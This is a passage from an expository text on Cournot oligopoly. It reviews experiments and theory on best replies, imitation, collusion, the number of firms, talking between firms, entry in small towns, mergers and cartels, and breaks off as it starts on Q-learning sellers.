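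These results do not rule out collusion. When two firms each make 30 units, each has a regret of 225 a year, the amount it could have gained by cheating if its rival's output had stayed the same. This figure leaves out any punishment that cheating might have brought. A patient firm that understood the threat of punishment would keep colluding despite the regret.

### How people adjust

Huck and colleagues tested the best-reply process with 48 participants in groups of four. Each group played a linear Cournot game for 40 periods, with a price of 100 − Q and a unit cost of 1, so the Nash total was 79.2. Participants could use an on-screen calculator to find the best reply to any total output by the others. In half of the groups, everyone could change output every period, and best replies should have made the total alternate between 0 and 198. In the other half, each participant had a one-in-three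 chance of having to keep the previous output, which should have made the process converge.

Neither version showed any instability. Over the last 35 periods, average total output was 82.8 in the groups that should have been unstable and 84.3 in the others, but the difference was not significant. Output varied less in the second half of the experiment than in the first, and individuals most often chose outputs close to the Nash level.

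The participants moved all the way to the best reply to the previous period only about 5 per cent of the time, even though the calculator made this easy. In the groups that could always adjust, they moved away from it in more than a fifth of cases. Huck and colleagues estimate that, on average, participants in these groups closed about 43 per cent of the gap to the best reply and also moved towards the average output of the other three.

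The stability is largely due to firms moving only part of the way towards their best replies. Four firms converge if they move less than 80 per cent of the way, and 43 per cent is close to ideal because it multiplies an error shared by all four by about −0.07, whereas full best replies would multiply it by −1.5. Moving towards the others' average doesn't affect a shared error, but it brings the firms' outputs closer together.

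Another candidate was fictitious play, in which each firm plays a best reply to the average of all its rivals' past outputs. If three firms in the running example each started at 20, they would each make 40 in the second year and 30 from then on. Fictitious play correctly predicts that the groups converge, but nearly half of the individual changes went in the direction opposite to its prediction.

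*Adaptation and convergence of behavior in repeated experimental Cournot games* (Rassenti and colleagues, 2000) reports less sign of convergence in markets with five sellers. Average total output was again slightly above the Nash level, but it kept varying over time, and individual choices differed from the equilibrium prediction. Huck and colleagues suggest this may be because the sellers had very different costs.

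In a 1998 duopoly experiment, James Cox and Mark Walker did find instability where theory predicts it. Participants converged to a stable equilibrium in one version but almost never played near an unstable one in the other. Huck and colleagues don't explain the contrast with their own results, but the two kinds of instability differ in an important way. A duopoly equilibrium that is unstable under best replies has other equilibria on either side, and even small steps towards best replies lead away from it. The linear market with four firms has only one equilibrium, and small enough steps always lead to it.

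## Why imitation can bring perfect competition with few firms

A firm that doesn't know the demand curve cannot work out its best reply, but it may be able to see which rival makes the most profit and copy that rival. If firms behave this way, two can be enough to bring the price down to marginal cost.

Suppose that the two firms in the running example each make the Nash output of 40 and earn 1,600. If one of them raises its output to 50, the price falls from 50 to 40, so it earns 50 × 30 = 1,500 and its rival earns 40 × 30 = 1,200. The change lowers the firm's own profit by 100 and its rival's by 400, so the larger firm now looks better run. If the rival copies it, both make 50 and earn 1,000. If one of them then makes 60, it earns 600 while its rival earns 500. Once the rival copies that too, the price is 10 and neither firm earns a profit.

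Firms that sell at the same price and have the same unit cost earn the same margin on every unit. When the price is above cost, the firm that sells the most therefore earns the most, and copying it raises total output and lowers the price. When the price is below cost, the firm that sells the least loses the least, and copying it lowers output and raises the price. This continues until the price equals cost.

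### Profit relative to rivals

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian proposed dropping the assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that firms try things out and the economic system selects among their attempts, much as natural selection does among organisms. Milton Friedman later suggested that the surviving firms would be those that behave as if they maximized profit, so economists could keep assuming profit maximization.

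Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that profit-maximizing firms are not always the most likely to survive when firms can influence the price. A firm that gives up some profit becomes less likely to survive, but if it harms its profit-maximizing rivals even more, it is still more likely to survive than they are. Schaffer calls this behaviour "spiteful", although the firm need not intend any harm. According to Radi's *Walrasian versus Cournot behavior in an oligopoly of boundedly rational firms*, Schaffer found that only the Walrasian output is evolutionarily stable for a duopoly with identical, constant unit costs. If both firms produce that output and one switches to a different output, the firm that switches earns less than its rival.

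The running example shows why. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, the first firm's lead in profit over the second is

(120 − q₁ − q₂) × (q₁ − q₂) = (60 − q₂)² − (60 − q₁)²

The firm whose output is closer to 60, the Walrasian output, therefore earns more. The profit-equalizing strategy described earlier exploits the same advantage. If a duopolist cares only about its lead over its rival, its best output is 60 whatever the rival makes, as long as the price stays above zero. A firm that wants to maximize its own profit has no such dominant output in the Cournot game. With more than two firms, the best output for getting ahead depends on what the others make, but no firm can get ahead of rivals that all make the Walrasian output.

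### Vega Redondo's theorem

Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, proved a result of this kind for any fixed number of firms. The firms in his model choose from a finite list of outputs that includes the Walrasian one. After each period, they see what every firm produced and earned, and copy the output that earned the most. Each firm also has some chance of keeping its old output and a small chance of trying one picked at random.

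Because firms never stop experimenting, the market never settles permanently in one state, meaning a list of what each firm produces. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the market spends in it does not shrink to zero as experiments become ever rarer. Vega Redondo showed that the only stochastically stable state is the one in which every firm produces the Walrasian output, so the market is almost always in that state when experiments are rare.

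Schipper gives a short proof, which has three steps:

1. Without experiments, copying eventually leads all the firms to the same output, and they then have nothing different to copy. Only states in which all outputs are equal can last.
2. From any other state of this kind, one experiment is enough to reach the Walrasian state. If a firm happens to try the Walrasian output, it earns more than the others, and they copy it.
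3. One experiment is never enough to leave the Walrasian state. A firm that tries another output earns less than the others and goes back to copying them. At least two firms must experiment at the same time.

In the linear game, a single formula proves the second and third steps. Suppose that m of the N firms make the Walrasian output w and the rest make x. The margin is then b(N − m)(w − x), so each firm at w earns more than each firm at x by

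b × (N − m) × (w − x)²

This lead is positive whether x is above or below w. Setting m to 1 gives the second step, and setting it to N − 1 gives the third. (If the firms flood the market and the price is zero, the formula no longer applies, but x must then be larger than w, so the firms at w lose less.)

If firms experiment a tenth as often, single experiments become ten times rarer, but two experiments at once become a hundred times rarer. The market therefore leaves the Walrasian state much less often than it returns, and the share of time it spends elsewhere shrinks to zero as experiments become rarer. Schipper adds that convergence is fast compared with many similar models, because one suitable experiment can start it. In the duopoly example, the experimenter does not have to choose exactly 60, because its rival will copy any output closer to 60 than the current one.

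According to Radi, the theorem needs only a Walrasian equilibrium and a demand curve that slopes downward, which need not be a straight line. Alós Ferrer, Ania Martínez and Vega-Redondo (1997), in *From walrasian oligopolies to natural monopoly*, reached the same outcome for two or more firms that also learn from their own experience and experiment only locally. Schipper extends the theorem to shared resources such as the fishery, where crews that copy the highest-earning boat end up fishing until the catch only just pays for the fuel.

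In Cournot's limit theorem, the price falls to marginal cost as firms are added, because each firm's effect on the price shrinks almost to nothing. Two imitators can also bring the price down to marginal cost, even though each has a large effect on it. When both produce 60, either could earn 900 by cutting its output to 30, so neither is playing a best reply. But its rival would then earn 1,800, so the firm that made the cut would copy its rival and go back to 60.

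### Firms that remember

When the firm in the opening example raised its output from 40 to 50, it earned 1,500 and its rival copied it. The rival must have forgotten that both firms had earned 1,600 the period before. In *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, Alós-Ferrer (2001) accepts such forgetting in biology, where creatures live for one period and their offspring replace them, but finds it harder to accept in firms, which survive and presumably try to learn.

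He let firms remember at least one earlier period and copy the most profitable output they could remember. The Walrasian state is then no longer the only stochastically stable one. Every state in which all firms produce the same output is stochastically stable if that output lies between the Nash and Walrasian levels, inclusive.

The running duopoly shows what holds the firms in this range:

| Both firms make | Each earns | One firm tries | It earns | Its rival earns | Most profitable output remembered |
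|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,800 | 40 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 40 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 40 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 60 | 600 | 500 | 50 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 45 | 1,125 | 1,250 | 50 |

When both firms produce 50 units, a firm that expands earns more than its rival but less than it did before, and the reverse is true for a firm that cuts back. In both cases, the firms return to 50 units each. Collusion at 30 units each still breaks down, because a firm that expands to 40 earns more than its rival and more than it did before.

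Leaving a state within the range takes two simultaneous experiments. If one firm moves from 50 to 55 while the other moves to 45, the price stays the same, the larger firm earns 1,100, and both firms then produce 55. If both firms instead try 45, each earns 1,350 and they stay there. Moving up is therefore no harder than moving down. With three or more firms, output falls less directly. Two experiments first take it above the Walrasian level, and a third then brings it down to a lower level. Alós-Ferrer tentatively suggests that such a market would go through rough cycles in which output creeps up, overshoots and falls back.

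His model assumes that marginal cost rises with output, but the steps for two firms also work with the constant marginal cost used here. The Nash and Walrasian prices are furthest apart when there are few firms, so memory weakens the prediction most in the case where Vega Redondo's theorem is most surprising.

Radi instead has firms copy one of two rules for setting output: playing a best reply to last period's output, or taking last period's price as given. Firms tend to switch to whichever rule earned more. If marginal cost rises steeply enough, they all end up as price-takers at the Walrasian output. If it rises more gently, price-takers overreact to last period's price, as in the cobweb process, and never settle at that output. All the firms may then adopt the best-reply rule and end up at the Nash output. So comparing themselves with rivals doesn't always lead firms to the Walrasian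 output.

### A small difference in fixed costs

The theorem also assumes that the most profitable firm owes its success to its output. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, show what can happen if one firm has a lower fixed cost and its rivals don't know it.

Suppose that both firms in the running example make 60 units, but one pays 50 less in fixed costs. If this firm cuts its output to 59, it earns 59 from its sales while its rival earns 60. Its profit is still 49 higher because of its lower fixed costs, so the rival copies it. The firm can repeat this with 58, 57 and so on, until both make 35 units, which is below the Nash output. If it then cut another unit, it would earn over 50 less from sales than its rival, which is more than it saves in fixed costs. With cuts of half a unit, it can bring both firms down to 10 units each.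 It can also lead its rival to outputs above 60.

Apesteguia and colleagues prove that for any difference in fixed costs, however small, every state in which all firms produce the same output becomes stochastically stable if the steps between outputs are small enough. With one-unit steps, a cost advantage of 0.5 would change nothing, because moving from 60 to 59 or 61 leaves a firm 1 behind in profit. Even in simulations of only 60 periods, in which firms experimented 10 or 20 per cent of the time, a cost difference raised average profits by more than 35 per cent.

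The same paper reports a test of this with 45 students in London, who played in groups of three for 60 periods. The price was 120 − Q and production was free, so the collusive output was 20 each, the Nash output 30 and the Walrasian output 40. Participants chose from 40 numbered actions that covered this range. They didn't know how their payoffs were calculated, but after each period they saw what everyone in their group had chosen and earned. In eight of the 15 groups, one player secretly received a bonus of 50 points every period, which has the same effect as a lower fixed cost.

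The bonus made no significant difference. Average output was 34.1 units without it and 34.7 with it, and the most common choice in both cases was 40. Profits excluding the bonus were about 40 per cent below the Nash level. The theory's weakness did not appear in participants' behaviour, though average output was a little closer to the Nash level than to the Walrasian one. Nobody could choose more than 40, so it is hard to tell whether participants had settled at the Walrasian output or would have gone past it.

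### Letting people see what their rivals earn

If imitation drives output up, people should produce more when they can see each rival's output and profit. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, tested this with 120 participants in groups of four. They used the same market as in their study of best replies, again over 40 periods and with participants sometimes having to keep their previous output. The Nash total is 79.2 and the Walrasian total is 99. The groups differed in what they knew:

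| Knew demand and costs | Saw each rival's output and profit | Average total output, last 35 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 84.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 90.7 |
| No | No | 102.1 |
| Partly | Yes | 105.1 |
| No | Yes | 146.7 |

People produced significantly more when they could see their rivals' results, whether or not they knew the demand and costs. They produced less when they knew more about the market. No group managed to collude.

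The cleanest evidence for imitation is the rise from 84.3 to 90.7, because these participants could all work out a best reply with an on-screen calculator. The groups that knew nothing about the market are harder to interpret. They overproduced even when they had no rivals' results to copy, and an average of 146.7 is far above anything that imitation predicts. Participants in that version lost money in almost every period, and Huck and colleagues suspect that some did not understand the situation. They therefore added the version with partial information, which told participants that the price falls as total output rises and that all the firms faced the same conditions. Output in these groups averaged 96.4 over the last 20 periods, close to the Walrasian total. (This average and the 105.1 in the table leave out one group, in which a participant almost always chose the maximum output.)

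Individual choices also partly fit the theory. In the groups with partial information, participants moved their output about 44 per cent of the way towards the most profitable firm's and about 27 per cent of the way towards their rivals' average. When they knew the whole market as well as their rivals' results, they moved mainly towards the best reply and their rivals' average output. Only a quarter of them showed a significant tendency to copy the most profitable firm.

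*Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans, 2002) compared three kinds of behaviour in markets with three firms. In theory, copying the most successful firm leads to the competitive output. Forming beliefs about what rivals will do and responding to them leads to the Nash output. Following the "exemplary" firm, whose output would be best for everyone if all adopted it, leads to collusion. If two firms in the running example make 30 and 40 units, the firm making 40 is more successful, but the firm making 30 is the exemplary one. Participants received one of three sets of information, each meant to encourage one kind of behaviour, and the results largely matched the predictions.

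Cartels want figures on each member's sales because such figures expose cheating, as the lysine cartel found. According to Huck and colleagues, competition authorities therefore often let trade associations publish only industry totals. They argue that their results suggest the opposite effect, since firms that saw one another's outputs and profits competed harder. But 40 periods may be too few to show what people eventually do with this information.

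### What happens over 1,200 periods

Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had 72 participants play 1,200 periods of four seconds each, in markets of two or three firms. Participants saw everyone's output and profit after each period but did not know how profit depended on output. They switched to new rivals every 400 periods. Buyers in each market spent 120 in total whatever the price, and each unit cost 10 to make.

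| Median output per firm | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| *Collusive output* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Nash output* | 3 | 2.67 |
| *Walrasian output* | 6 | 4 |

For the first 50 periods, play was very competitive, as in the earlier experiments. Output then fell past the Nash level without settling there, and came close to the fully collusive level in markets with two firms. With three firms, output fell more slowly and results varied more, although one group colluded perfectly in the last 400 periods.

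Participants changed what they copied. In the first 50 periods, they moved about 60 per cent of the way towards the highest output in their market, which was also the most profitable. By the last 50 periods, they had stopped doing this and moved towards their rivals' average output instead, regardless of how profitable it was. They also tended to keep changing output in the same direction if the last change had raised their profit, and to reverse direction if it had not.

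Simple matching can support collusion. At the Nash output, a firm that cuts output alone earns less, but both firms earn more if its rival matches the cut. Matching also punishes cheating. In the running duopoly example, a firm that raises its output from 30 units to 45 earns 2,025 once, but after its rival matches the increase, both earn 1,350.

The participants learned to collude without working out the threat of Nash reversion that theorists use to explain collusion. In a paid quiz after some sessions, Friedman and colleagues asked 24 of them whether a firm would earn more from the Nash output or the Walrasian output when its rivals made the Nash output. All 24 wrongly chose the Walrasian output. Most did know that a firm could gain by breaking a collusive arrangement, and collusion tended to collapse in the last few periods before a change of rivals.

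The 50 periods of competitive play lasted less than four minutes, whereas 50 periods took over an hour in earlier studies. This suggests that people give up imitation after enough repetition rather than after enough time to think. The later move away from competition also weakens the case for publishing individual firms' figures, because the information that first made these markets competitive later allowed players to match one another's cuts in output.

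Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, a comment with the same main title, repeated the experiment with six two-firm markets and six four-firm markets. They kept the 1,200 four-second periods but used the same straight-line demand and unit cost as Huck and colleagues. Participants faced the same rivals throughout, which should have made collusion easier.

| Average total output | Two firms | Four firms |
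|---|---|---|
| Periods 1–50 | 74.5 | 116.2 |
| Periods 401–800 | 59.0 | 91.0 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 58.6 | 89.0 |
| *Collusive total* | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| *Nash total* | 66 | 79.2 |
| *Walrasian total* | 99 | 99 |

With two firms, average output again fell below the Nash level. With four, it also fell, but it stopped falling after about 600 periods, still between the Nash and Walrasian totals. Alós-Ferrer predicts this range for imitators with memory, although individual markets differed widely. Three of the six duopolies sustained the collusive output, and the other three settled near the Nash output. Among the markets with four firms, three stayed near the Walrasian output. Only one ever came close to the collusive output, around period 800, and it later returned to the Nash level.

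One possible reason is that matching works less well in a larger group. When one of two firms cuts its output by three units, a rival that matches it also cuts by three. With four firms, the same cut lowers the average output of each other firm's rivals by only one unit, so a firm that tries to lead the market towards collusion gets a much weaker response.

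## How many firms it takes in experiments and real markets

Participants in most of the imitation experiments did not know how profit depended on output. When people do know this, two firms still collude more often than four, and economists have tried to find out why. The number of sellers also matters in real markets, but the evidence rarely shows whether collusion is the reason.

### From two firms to six

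The best-known test is Huck, Normann and Oechssler's *Two are few and four are many* (2004). Their 84 participants were divided into markets of two, three, four or five firms, with six markets of each size, and stayed in the same market for 25 rounds. As in their imitation experiment, the price was 100 − Q and the unit cost was 1, so total output is 99 at the Walrasian outcome and 49.5 under collusion.

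In the experiments reported in "Two Are Few and Four Are Many", average output was 0.89 of the Nash level with two firms, 0.99 with three, 0.98 with four and 1.05 with five. Two of the six duopolies were collusive, and none of the larger markets was. The title plays on Selten's "4 are few and 6 are many", but the firms in Selten's model could sign enforceable contracts. Without contracts, the line between few and many seems to fall lower.

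Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, used the same demand and cost with two, four and six firms. Participants could talk in only some of the markets. The table shows total output in the silent markets of both experiments as a share of the Walrasian total. In theory, this share is N/(N + 1) in the Nash equilibrium and one half under collusion.

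| Firms | Nash prediction | Huck and colleagues | Fonseca and colleagues, no talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 59% | 58% |
| 3 | 75% | 74% | – |
| 4 | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| 5 | 83% | 88% | – |
| 6 | 86% | – | 91% |

Two firms produce less than the Nash total and five or six produce slightly more, so output rises faster with the number of firms than the theory predicts. With five firms, the margin between price and cost was about a quarter smaller than in the Nash equilibrium. But there were only six to nine markets of each size, and the excess with six firms was borderline statistically significant.

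The duopoly average of 0.89 also combines two different outcomes. If the two collusive markets in the first experiment produced exactly the collusive total, the other four must have averaged about 0.96 of the Nash level. A typical duopoly was therefore either colluding or close to Nash, and few would have been at 0.89.

To compare experiments with different demand curves, Engel (2007), in *How Much Collusion*, measured how far results were from the Nash outcome as a percentage of the distance to full collusion, the best outcome for the firms. He also did this starting from the Walrasian outcome. His data cover about 700 experimental settings. In the experiments by Huck and colleagues, two-firm markets were 44 per cent of the way from the Nash outcome to full collusion, and three-firm markets only 3 per cent.

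Huck and colleagues also reviewed earlier Cournot experiments, which showed some collusion between two firms and very little among three or more. For a long time it was unclear whether three firms collude more than four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined a meta-analysis with two new experiments on 368 participants. They found that tacit collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four, and that three firms collude more than four whether or not the firms are alike.

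In all these experiments, participants knew how many rivals they had. Odenkirchen (2020), in *Collusion and Competition in Oligopolistic Markets*, describes a Cournot experiment in which some did not. A firm can then produce more than the Nash output so that its rivals overestimate the number of competitors and reduce their own output. Participants mostly played Nash in their first repeated game. In their second, total output was higher and firms' individual outputs were less equal, which suggests that some participants had discovered this strategy.

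### When firms can talk

Fonseca and colleagues let participants in half of their markets exchange typed messages for a minute before the first round and for 30 seconds before each later one. Participants could write anything that didn't reveal their identity, and their promises were not binding.

| Firms | Total output, no talking | Total output, talking | Joint profit, no talking | Joint profit, talking |
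|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7 | 49.7 | 2,261 | 2,429 |
| 4 | 76.9 | 48.0 | 1,545 | 2,386 |
| 6 | 89.6 | 54.1 | 985 | 2,293 |

When firms could talk, total output was close to the collusive level of 49.5 in markets of every size, and the number of firms no longer made a significant difference. In markets with four firms, all four produced within one unit of their share of the collusive output in 67 per cent of rounds when they could talk, and in none when they could not. Firms coordinated by naming these shares in their messages, where 25 was especially common in duopolies, 12 in markets with four firms and 8 in markets with six.

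This is hard to explain with the theory of repeated games. After round 20, each round was followed by another with probability 5/6, which acts as a discount factor of 0.83. Six firms need only 0.67 to sustain collusion by threatening to return to the Nash output, so the silent firms could in principle have colluded too. Talking could help people settle on one of the many possible equilibria, which six people have little hope of doing in silence. It did not change the payoffs or make promises enforceable.

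*Communication in Cournot Competition*, a 2014 experiment by Israel Waichman, Till Requate and Ch'ng Kean Siang, compared markets of two and three firms, with both students and managers as participants. Without communication, duopolies colluded more often than markets with three firms, although the difference was not significant among the managers. Managers produced less than students when participants could only choose from prepared messages, but the two groups behaved alike when they could write freely.

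What firms talk about also matters. In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020) ran Cournot experiments with several markets. Some firms could exchange verifiable information about their past conduct, while others could make non-binding statements about their future conduct. The statements about future conduct raised prices more than the verifiable information, which raised them only slightly. The lysine cartel needed sales figures to detect cheating, but its members had already agreed on how much each should sell.

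Fonseca and colleagues conclude that illegal cartels could be rarer in the most concentrated industries, because firms there already earn much of the collusive profit without an agreement. Talking raised profit by about 84 per firm in duopolies, 210 with four firms and 218 with six. If joining a cartel meant an expected fine of 100 per firm in each round, firms would gain by talking in markets of four or six, but not in duopolies.

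### The number of firms or the incentive to collude

Larger groups collude less when they cannot talk, perhaps because coordination is harder with more people. But adding firms also lowers the Friedman index, the gain from colluding relative to the temptation to cheat, from 0.89 with two firms to 0.64 with four. An ordinary experiment that adds firms therefore changes both the difficulty of coordinating and the incentive to collude.

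Adding firms may also change how cooperative confused participants appear. Hanaki and Masiliūnas point out that each firm's Nash output falls as firms are added, while the range of outputs participants can choose from stays the same. In their own version of the ordinary market, this range was 0 to 50, and the Nash output was 26.7 with two firms and 16 with four. Someone who picks a number at random will choose 25 on average, which is slightly below the Nash output in a duopoly but over 50 per cent above it in a market with four firms. Confused participants will therefore look cooperative in small markets and competitive in large ones.

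People are not that confused, but the argument also works with milder confusion. In a quantal response equilibrium, people make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more profit it loses them. With a plausible amount of error, this model predicts average output at the Nash level with two firms and 29 per cent above it with four. Participants produced 2 per cent and 30 per cent more than the Nash output, respectively. The amount of error was close to the value that best fits the data, so the match is less impressive than it looks, although the same value worked for both market sizes.

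To separate the effects, Hanaki and Masiliūnas ran markets in which the number of firms changed but the incentives did not. They altered how much a rival's output lowers a firm's price:

price = 81 − own output − θ × (total output of the rivals)

In an ordinary Cournot market, θ is 1. They set it to 3/(N − 1), which is 3 with two firms, 1.5 with three and 1 with four. A single rival in a duopoly therefore lowers a firm's price as much as three rivals, each producing the same amount, would in an ordinary market. With a unit cost of 1, the collusive output is 10 per firm, the Nash output 16 and the Walrasian output 20 in markets of all three sizes, and the Friedman index is always 0.64.

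They also limited outputs to between 8 and 24, which put the Nash output in the middle, and relabelled them 0 to 16 so that none of the three benchmarks had a round number as its label. For half of the participants, the labels were reversed, so 0 stood for the highest output.

| | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary markets, output relative to Nash | 1.02 | – | 1.30 |
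| Markets with fixed incentives, output relative to Nash | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Markets with fixed incentives, rounds out of 20 in which a firm chose a collusive output | 5.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

With incentives fixed, the number of firms had no significant effect on average output or profit. The direction of the labels had a larger effect, mainly because participants liked to choose 10, which stood for a high output under one labelling and a low output under the other.

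In the third row's data, individual firms chose outputs near the collusive level almost twice as often in duopolies as in markets with four firms. They also chose very high outputs more often in duopolies, so the averages were the same. Hanaki and Masiliūnas suggest that this is because the average output of three rivals varies less than the output of one, so extreme choices are less often the best reply in the larger markets.

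Their experiment supports the view that incentives cause much of the usual effect, but I would not conclude from it that coordination is equally easy in groups of any size.

The ordinary duopolies in this study did not collude. They produced 1.02 times the Nash output, compared with 0.89 times in the duopolies of Huck and colleagues, so adding firms could not have reduced collusion. Output differed between market sizes because four-firm markets produced even more than the Walrasian total. The 20 rounds had a known end, and participants could call up a graph of every firm's output and profit. In earlier experiments, such information encouraged participants to copy the most profitable firm.

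Despite this result, the number of firms can still be a useful guide to ordinary markets. No duopoly in identical goods has a θ of 3, because a rival's unit lowers the common price exactly as much as a firm's own. In the linear game, going from four firms to two therefore always changes the incentives as well. Hanaki and Masiliūnas argue that competition authorities should look at incentives rather than concentration. This makes most sense for mergers between firms that hardly compete with each other, because these reduce the number of firms but barely change the incentive to raise prices.

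### Later tests

Masiliūnas lists his 2021 study with Hanaki among his working papers. Two later experiments also held incentives fixed, but used repeated prisoner's dilemmas instead of Cournot markets. Both found that the number of players matters.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, studied groups of two, three, four, six and nine players. They kept four payoffs the same in all groups: when everyone cooperates, when nobody does, when one player alone defects and when one player alone cooperates. This also kept the critical discount factor the same. Average cooperation still fell steadily with group size, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine.

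They attribute this to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other players will do. Suppose a player wants to cooperate for as long as everyone else does, and thinks each of the others has an even chance of doing the same. The chance that they all will is one half with one other player, but only 1 in 256 with eight others. Starting to cooperate is therefore much riskier in the larger group, even though the payoffs from success are the same.

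Experience increased cooperation only in small groups. Each participant played 21 repeated games, and cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven. Participants in the Cournot experiment with fixed incentives played only one game of 20 rounds, which may have been too short for such a difference to emerge. Friedman and colleagues also saw collusion only after far more than 20 rounds.

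Cooperation fell sharply when players could choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. Cournot firms also have this kind of choice, so the high cooperation rates in two-action games probably overstate how easily these firms would collude.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) compared groups of two and four and also varied the gain from defecting. When that gain stayed the same, the larger groups sustained much less cooperation. When it was reduced for the larger groups, the two changes offset each other. More firms and a stronger incentive to cheat therefore seem to be partly interchangeable obstacles to cooperation, which fits both the usual reading and much of what Hanaki and Masiliūnas argue.

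Letting players talk before the game removed most of the uncertainty. In a version where fewer than 1 per cent had started by cooperating without talking, 95 per cent did so after a free-form chat, and cooperation later in the game averaged 80 per cent. But when Boczoń and colleagues lowered the discount factor until cooperation was only just an equilibrium, the benefit of talking disappeared.

### Small towns with few sellers

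Experimenters can choose the number of firms, but in real markets firms enter where they expect to make money. A town with five tyre dealers is likely to be larger or richer than a town with one, so comparing their prices is a poor way to measure the effect of competition. Economists also rarely know what it costs a firm to make one more unit.

Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss studied the effect of competition without data on prices or costs in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991). They looked at doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated American towns, and estimated how large a town must be to support one seller, two sellers and so on. If a second seller does not affect margins, a town needs twice as many people to support two sellers as to support one. If it needs more than that, competition has probably cut the profit earned from each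 customer.

In the linear game, colluding firms earn as much per customer as a monopolist does, so the number of people needed per firm stays the same as more firms enter. In the Nash equilibrium, profit per customer is lower by a factor of r, the temptation ratio, so each firm needs r times as many people to cover the same fixed cost.

| Sellers | Collusion | Cournot | Tyre dealers | Doctors | Plumbers |
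|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The last three columns show Bresnahan and Reiss's estimates of people per seller, relative to a town with one seller. A town needed about 500 people to support one tyre dealer but about 1,800 to support two. The fourth and fifth dealers each needed about as many people as each dealer already there. Bresnahan and Reiss conclude that most of the change in competition comes with the second and third firms.

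Cournot theory partly fits this pattern. In the running example, the second and third firms account for three quarters of the fall in price between one firm and five. But the theory predicts that people per firm will rise slightly with the second seller and keep rising after that, whereas in the markets for doctors and tyre dealers the figure jumps and then barely changes.

The jump could mean that two sellers compete much harder than Cournot firms, or that the second seller has higher costs than the first, perhaps because it has to settle for a worse location or win over customers loyal to the first. Data on town size alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

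The levelling off is just as ambiguous, because profit per customer stops falling both when competition has lowered prices as far as it can and when sellers have settled into charging the same high price. The plumbers' figures look almost exactly like perfect collusion, but they would look the same if a single plumber already had little power over the price because people could call someone from the next town or fix the leak themselves.

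Jean Abraham, Martin Gaynor and William Vogt applied the method to American hospitals in 2007 and added the number of patients treated, which can help distinguish stronger competition from higher fixed costs for later entrants. Either would raise the population needed per hospital, but only stronger competition should also attract more patients. They found that entry increased the number of patients and most of the effect again came from the second and third hospitals, with little from the fourth. Fonseca and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Yan Li and Bruce Lyons in which telecommunications markets, by contrast, became much more competitive once they had more than three firms.

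### Mergers and cartels

A merger changes the number of firms at a known date, which makes it easier to compare prices before and after. In 2008, Miller and Coors, the second- and third-largest American brewers, combined their US operations. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg found in 2017 that the two brewers' prices rose abruptly by about 6 per cent soon afterwards, and so did those of their largest rival, Anheuser-Busch.

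A price rise of this kind is not evidence of collusion on its own. In the running example, a merger that leaves two firms instead of three raises the price from 40 to 50 even if both firms play best replies. Miller and Weinberg therefore estimated demand and costs and calculated what the brewers would have charged if each had maximized its own profit. The rival's increase was too large to fit that calculation, which points to some coordination. This conclusion depends on their model of the beer market. That market also differs from the Cournot model, because brewers set prices for distinct brands instead of choosing quantities of an identical good.

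Prosecuted cartels provide direct evidence of collusion. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many studies of them in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). The cartels lasted about five years on average, but many broke up within a year, others survived for five to ten years, and a few lasted for decades. Cheating ended some cartels, but the bigger problems were new competitors and the need to renegotiate when market conditions changed, neither of which is included in the linear game.

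Many cartels have more members than we would expect from experiments without communication. Arthur Fraas and Douglas Greer's 1977 study of American price-fixing cases found a median of eight firms. Levenstein and Suslow found "no simple relationship between industry concentration and the likelihood of collusion".

Davies and Olczak (2008) examined the mergers that the European Commission had challenged because they might lead to tacit collusion. The Commission seemed to worry about this only when the merger would leave two firms of fairly similar size. Davies and Olczak note that this pattern matches the results of experiments on tacit collusion but contrasts sharply with the evidence from prosecuted cartels.

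The experiments in which participants could talk suggest a way to reconcile the two. Firms in a duopoly may collude without an agreement and so never appear in a sample of cartels, whereas eight firms have to talk, which leaves evidence. The sample also includes only cartels that the authorities discovered, and a cartel with more members has more people who might expose it. We therefore cannot infer from the size of known cartels how many firms it takes to make collusion unlikely.

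## What learning algorithms and language models do in Cournot markets

In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak published a test of Cournot markets in which the sellers were computer programs using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error what each action is worth. After each period, the program updates its estimate for the action it just took, moving it part of the way towards the result. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

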